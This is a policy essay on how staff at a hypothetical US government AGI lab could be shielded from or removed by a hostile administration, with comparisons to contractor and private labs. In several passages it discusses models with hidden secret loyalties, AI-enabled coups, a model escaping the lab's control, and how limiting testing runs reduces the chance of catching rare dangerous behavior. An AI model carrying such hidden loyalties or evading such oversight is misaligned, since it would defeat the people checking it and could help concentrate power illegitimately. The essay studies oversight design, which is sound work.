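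### Proposals for a government-led lab

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reported that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* pointed out that the short recommendation was the most detailed account of the plan. The recommendation did not say who would employ the lab's safety staff.

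Others have proposed government projects with different aims. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI Memo* (2025) called for "moonshot" programs to stay ahead of China. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, favored a broader effort like the Apollo program, but acknowledged that this might seem unrealistic while the administration was shrinking the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) warned that ordinary procedures, such as public comment periods, would be too slow. Skipping them could leave safety staff less protected, since the comment period for Schedule Policy/Career helped delay it by more than a year.

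It is far from certain that the government will build such a lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that this didn't seem very likely (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). Critics object to the goal itself, and Tegmark (2024) called a race to build AGI "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*.

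#### A detailed plan for staff

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) discusses staffing much more fully in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Under this plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a model's training by contacting one designated person. Keeping it halted for more than about an hour would require approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. The technical teams would also have to convince the board that a model was safe before training it, using it inside the lab or giving it wider access. Approval would require a supermajority of the board.

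Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a formal dissent process, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel from outside their chain of command would review the dispute, and they could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, and a special inspector general could audit the lab's safety practices.

These arrangements would work best under leaders who want to hear about danger but might not hear about it in time. A hostile administration would first try to control the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress create it by statute, on the model of the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five Senate-confirmed members, with no more than three from one party. But the proposal predates the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which probably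 lets the president dismiss the members at will.

The requirement for the board's approval would still matter, because the lab could not legally continue its main project with an empty board. If the board could only veto dangerous steps, the president could remove the obstacle by dismissing its members. With approval required, the president would also have to find replacements whom the Senate would confirm, which could take months. The president might choose people who would approve anything, but the Senate could question them in public.

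Hastings-Woodhouse also identifies gaps in whistleblower protections. Nobody has tested whether the current law protects employees who use an official dissent channel. Contractors' employees who report a danger to public health or safety must show that it is "substantial and specific", which is difficult when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. One suggested remedy is to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a disaster less likely. This would help staff who lose their jobs for speaking up, but it would not stop the lab from ignoring the staff it keeps.

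#### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing program to a state AI lab is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It connects the department's 17 national laboratories and draws on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its director, Darío Gil, is a political appointee who also serves as the department's under secretary for science.

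Companies supply the most advanced models for the Genesis Mission, so it is not a state AI lab. Scientists use these models through a shared gateway, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. The Energy Department also plans its own family of science models and will let anyone download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

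Arcee AI, a private company, is building even the first of these models, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI (2026) announced that it would secure the computing power and train the model, while the laboratories' scientists would design tests and check the results. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) presents the program as an alliance of laboratories, industry and universities. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* states that people will approve decisions about safety and publication, but it gives no rule for what happens if a political leader overrules them. If the government later decided to build the most advanced models itself, it would already have a director, computers and a large contractor workforce.

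### Two hundred safety staff under three employers

The lab could employ its safety staff in three main ways. They could be civil servants in a department such as Commerce or Energy, employees of a national security agency such as the NSA, or employees of a university or company that runs a national laboratory under contract, as at 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. The NSA already has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program and wants access to all AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

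Suppose the department's 200 safety staff consist of 5 career executives, 25 team leaders and policy advisers, 90 other tenured specialists, 50 people on probation and 30 on fixed terms. The national security agency has the same mix, but only 20 of its staff are veterans with ordinary appeal rights. At the contractor-run laboratory, all 200 are private employees.

#### The first days

The president could replace a politically appointed director almost immediately, as happened at the AI testing center, where a new head lasted four days. At a contractor-run laboratory, the operator employs the director, but the Energy Department normally has to approve the choice. The operator could refuse to remove a director whom the department disliked, but few operators would refuse for long, because the department judges their performance and decides whether to extend their contracts.

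Cutting off the staff's access to models and computing would do more damage. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts at a task. Testers who can run it 3,000 times have about a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If the lab allows them only 100 runs, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The lab would lose most of its ability to find the problem even if all 200 staff kept their jobs and pay.

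No outside body could quickly reverse such a decision. Civil servants generally can't appeal to the MSPB over lost computing time, and a court would be reluctant to decide how a laboratory should share its machines. A contractor could object, but the government would probably own the computers. Congress could pass a law guaranteeing the testers minimum access, but someone would still have to show that the lab had broken the guarantee, possibly in a secret dispute about classified systems.

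An administration could also stop publication within days, as the administration did in June 2026 with most of the testing center's reports on models. This would be easiest at a national security agency, where much of the work would be classified from the start. A university running the lab might defend its scientists' right to publish, but the government could still classify the results or hold them for review.

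Staff could still warn Congress. An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the committees received it more than six weeks after the whistleblower filed it, which is long enough for a lab to train or deploy a model.

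#### The first months

Managers at any of the three labs could reassign safety staff without cutting their pay, for example by moving a specialist in deceptive models to customer support tools. A civil servant who refused could face dismissal, and a contractor's employee would have to rely on the operator's policies. Reassignment also spreads a team across several offices, so its members can no longer check one another's work.

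The department could dismiss its 50 probationary staff within weeks. It would probably need a presidential order to move the 25 team leaders and advisers into Schedule Policy/Career. The first such order took more than a year, but the rules now exist, so another could take weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could forbid agencies to spend money on reclassifying posts. Congress could include this ban in a large spending bill, which a president is less likely to veto than a separate civil service bill, but it might have to renew the ban every year.

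The national security agency would have little need to reclassify its staff, since 180 of the 200 would have no ordinary right to appeal a dismissal. The defense secretary can also dismiss defense intelligence employees in the national interest when normal procedures would endanger national security. The secretary must tell Congress, but Congress can't veto the decision.

Suspending security clearances could remove staff from all three labs at once. Any lab that built the government's most powerful AI would probably require clearances. The Merit Systems Protection Board can't review the reasons for a suspension, so civil servants in a department would lose much of their legal advantage. The Energy Department's rules give contractor employees a hearing before one of its administrative judges, but they usually lose access first.

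#### A year or more

The department would normally have to give 60 days' notice of a layoff. A large contractor must generally give the same notice when it closes a unit with at least 50 employees. The contractor's staff may also have rights under their contracts. In 2008 the new operator of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, laid off more than 400 permanent employees. Five of them won about $2.7 million for breach of contract in 2013, and 129 settled for about $37 million in 2015, but the money did not preserve their work.

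Congress decides the lab's budget, so a hostile president might need its help to close the safety division openly. But the administration could delay the division's money, spend it on other parts of the lab or ask Congress to cancel it. The October 2026 order against the Agriculture Department's reorganization shows that spending rules can stop such changes if Congress writes them clearly. These rules would offer less protection if Congress gave the lab one large sum and let its leaders divide it.

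Contractor-run laboratories can lose money faster, because agencies can order them to stop particular projects. In May 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory laid off 114 people, citing stop-work orders, new federal directives and budget changes. Replacing the operator takes much longer. After a leak of radioactive tritium at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Energy Department ended the operator's contract in May 1997, and a new operator took over ten months later. At Los Alamos, the department decided in December 2015 not to extend the contract, and the new operator arrived nearly three years later. New operators usually have to offer jobs to most existing staff, so changing the contractor is a poor way to remove specialists quickly.

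#### Speed and possible obstacles

The times and obstacles in the table are inferences about a hypothetical lab. The last column gives the nearest real case, if there is one.

| Action | Civil servants in a department | Staff of a national security agency | Contractor's employees | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the director | Days; no quick obstacle | Days; no quick obstacle | Days to weeks; the operator could resist | AI testing center, 2026 |
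| Cut access to models and computing | Hours; no quick obstacle | Hours; no quick obstacle | Hours to days; the operator could object | None |
| Stop publication | Days; Congress could demand the findings | Hours to days; the intelligence committees could demand them | Days to weeks; the operator or Congress could object | AI testing center, 2026 |
| Reassign staff | Days to weeks; few grounds for appeal | Days; few grounds for appeal | Weeks; the operator could refuse | Interior Department, 2017 |
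| Reclassify posts | Weeks to over a year; Congress or the courts | Little need | Does not apply | Schedule Policy/Career, 2026 |
| Suspend clearances | Same day; limited review afterward | Same day; mostly internal review | Same day; a department hearing afterward | Clearance revocations, 2025 |
| Lay off the division | Two months or more; Congress or the courts | Weeks or more; mainly Congress | Usually two months or more; the operator, or contract claims afterward | Health department, 2025; Livermore, 2008 |
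| Withdraw money | Months to a year; Congress or the courts | Months to a year; mainly Congress | Days for a stop-work order; the operator could use other funds | Agriculture Department, 2026; National Renewable Energy Laboratory, 2025 |
| Change the contractor | Does not apply | Does not apply | Ten months to three years; Congress | Brookhaven, 1997; Los Alamos, 2015–18 |

Civil servants have the strongest formal protection against dismissal, but an administration might not need to dismiss many of them. The department could remove the 50 probationary staff and let the 30 fixed terms expire over about two years. If the other 120 left at the same rate as NSF shrank from late 2024 to early 2026, the team would lose about 39 of them. With a hiring freeze, it would shrink from 200 to about 81 without any disputed dismissals of tenured employees.

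Contractor-run laboratories could do better under some hostile administrations. Federal hiring freezes and deferred resignation offers don't cover their staff, and a university operator could move a threatened team to other research. But this depends heavily on the operator's willingness to resist pressure. If it gave in, its staff could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. They could complain of retaliation to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head, a presidential appointee, then has 30 days to decide before the employee can sue. The inspector general might also be dismissed, as about 17 were by President Trump in January 2025.

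### Why the administration might keep them

A lab that needs its safety staff has a practical reason not to drive them away. The Energy Department recalled most of the nuclear weapons staff it dismissed in 2025 once officials understood the staff's work. Something similar happened during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In July 2026 the Air Force told defense contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control systems by September 1, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relayed a New York Times report. About a month later, it said they didn't have to remove them immediately. The NSA also kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software, because officials thought losing it would make military systems harder to protect.

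These cases show that an administration may reverse a decision that threatens something it wants. They are less reassuring for people whose job is to recommend delaying a model. The Air Force needed Anthropic's software but not the company's limits on military use.

Some safety staff would be much more secure than others. A president who wanted a powerful AI system would also want it to follow instructions, keep secrets and resist hackers. Engineers who worked on these problems would be hard to replace, and a mass resignation could delay the whole project. Staff who estimated the chance of a disaster would be easier to remove, because the lab could build its next model without them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate team for this work so that pressure to build doesn't distort its estimates, but a team outside the main project would also be easier to close.

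Congress might protect the division if members of both parties valued its reports. It could require the staff to brief its committees regularly, so that members would notice if the briefings stopped. Courts could also reverse unlawful dismissals, but judging by the cases of 2025 and 2026, final rulings would often take a year or more. By then, a lab that released a new model every few months could have replaced the disputed system several times.

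### Jobs without influence

The White House stopped most of the testing center's public reports on models without dismissing its staff. AP noted that in September President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would monitor it. In a state AI lab, the builders could likewise end up checking their own work, with the safety staff seeing only what the builders choose to show them.

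Keeping the safety staff would have some value even if they lost their access. They would preserve methods and records for the next administration, and the lab could restore their access in a day if its leaders changed their minds, whereas rebuilding a dismissed team could take years. But a model could escape the lab's control, or a foreign government could steal it, before the next election. Still having the staff who could have prevented this would then do little to make up for the harm.

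The safety staff's presence could even do harm, because a president could tell Congress that 200 experts had worked on safety when they had tested only an early version of the model or received too little computing time. Staff in that position would have to choose between resigning, which would remove the last people able to object, and staying, which would lend their reputation to decisions they had not influenced. A public count of the tests they had requested and been refused would help outsiders judge whether they had been allowed to test the model properly.

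### When protected staff resist a cautious president

Job protections don't depend on whether an expert is right or careful. Suppose an administration that favored speed hired the lab's staff, and voters then elected a president who wanted to pause the lab's work. The staff might believe that a pause would let China take the lead. Civil service law would protect them just as it would protect staff who wanted more caution, and they could delay the new president's orders or supply only the evidence against a pause.

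The nuclear weapons laboratories offer a precedent. In 1978 President Carter was seeking a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, then both run by the University of California, met him and argued that without testing, the country could not be sure its weapons would work. The administration weakened its position, and the negotiators never completed the treaty. Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos director, later claimed that he and his Livermore counterpart had changed Carter's mind. This may exaggerate their role, since military leaders also opposed the ban.

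The directors were entitled to give Carter their honest opinion, but few people outside the laboratories knew enough to check it. Norris Bradbury, who had led Los Alamos before Agnew, joined two other experts in telling Carter that the country could keep its weapons reliable without nuclear tests. A president who depended on a single AI lab might have no comparable outside experts to consult, especially if the lab had hired most of the specialists and classified its results.

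*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the general problem as a "capability-accountability trap", in which a government needs more expertise to deal with new technology, but that expertise makes its work harder for courts, Congress and the public to understand. The article also notes that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. Those cuts would leave a president with fewer independent people to judge whether a lab's advice was too cautious or too reckless.

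A fair rule would protect staff who report findings but not those who refuse a lawful decision after leaders have heard their objections. That boundary would be hard to draw in a lab where one engineer can halt training. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use a safety alarm to sabotage the project, so longer halts would need senior approval. This requirement would also stop a protected employee from imposing a personal view for more than an hour or so, but it would not stop staff from quietly working slowly, which is hard to detect in any large organization.

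### A lab staffed by loyalists

A president could respond to this resistance by hiring only loyal supporters. In most agencies, the main harm would be lost skill, but in a state AI lab, such hiring could also make it easier for the president to stay in power illegally.

*AI-enabled coups*, by the research group Forethought, describes how advanced AI could help a leader or insiders seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove much of that restraint. A leader could openly make the systems loyal to one person, or insiders could give them a secret loyalty. The danger would be greatest if one project had much more powerful AI than its competitors, which is the usual aim of a national AGI project.

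Refusals by officials sometimes matter. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Safety staff in a state AI lab could object earlier, because they might find a hidden loyalty in a system before the government deployed it. If the president had replaced those staff, a later refusal by soldiers might no longer matter much.

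Both the number of reviewers and how the lab chose them would matter. Suppose 20 people can inspect a model, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding and reporting a hidden loyalty. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 88 percent. If the lab hires for loyalty and each person's chance falls to 1 percent, the combined chance falls to about 18 percent. People watch their colleagues and share the same fears, so even 20 independent-minded reviewers might do worse than 88 percent.

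This is a serious argument against choosing safety staff for their politics, but it doesn't prove that a president who replaces them is planning a coup, since presidents also have ordinary reasons to want staff who support their policies. A coup would also require the lab's AI to have abilities far beyond those of its rivals, the government to give it control over weapons or essential services, and Congress, the courts and the armed forces to fail to stop its use.

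Secure jobs would not remove the danger either. *AI-enabled coups* lists the leaders of advanced AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to attempt such a coup. Presidential control is a safeguard against a lab director whom nobody else could dismiss, who might be as dangerous as a president whom nobody could refuse. Independent safety staff are a safeguard against such a president.

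The best protection would therefore be to divide the checking between two teams with different employers. The lab's own team could inspect each model, and a second team working for Congress could repeat the most important tests. A president could fill the first team with supporters but could not appoint the second. The second team would need its own access to the model, since the first team's report would be of little use if that team had chosen to hide something. Sharing access would make leaks and theft more likely, so a small, heavily guarded second team would be more realistic than a large one.

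### How private labs compare

Safety staff at private AI companies have no civil service protection. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, the company dissolved the team. It did not need to accuse anyone of misconduct or wait for a hearing to do so. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

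Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research. The main advantage of having several private labs is that when one loses interest in a safety problem, its experts can take their skills and much of what they have learned to another. They may also be able to speak publicly about why they left, although OpenAI had previously pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. An employee of a state AI lab with a security clearance could face prosecution for revealing details of a dangerous test.

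Staff at a private company can sometimes change its decisions, too. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze intelligence and help choose targets, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. But the government continued the program, and Palantir took over Google's contract (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

A hostile administration can also pressure private labs. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Other companies then made deals that appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models. The government could therefore weaken the effect of Anthropic's rules without dismissing any of its staff.

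Anthropic could earn money from other customers and sue in its own name, defenses that a government laboratory would lack. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The president could simply replace a state AI lab's director who resisted the same demand.

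Private control has its own problems. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has become so dependent on a few companies that it has limited ability to oversee the models it uses in war. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, even at some extra cost. A company may also weaken its safety work to keep up with competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single government project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it, though competition with China would remain.

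An AI lab may be partly public and partly private. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that governments are gaining control through shareholdings, contracts and access to computing rather than by seizing companies. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Safety staff at a partly state-owned company could face pressure from the White House and still be private employees whom the company could dismiss at will.

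If the government had a full monopoly on training the most advanced models, safety staff who resigned could still teach, write or test older systems, but they could not continue their previous work at another American laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use its emergency economic powers to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train such models, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows this.
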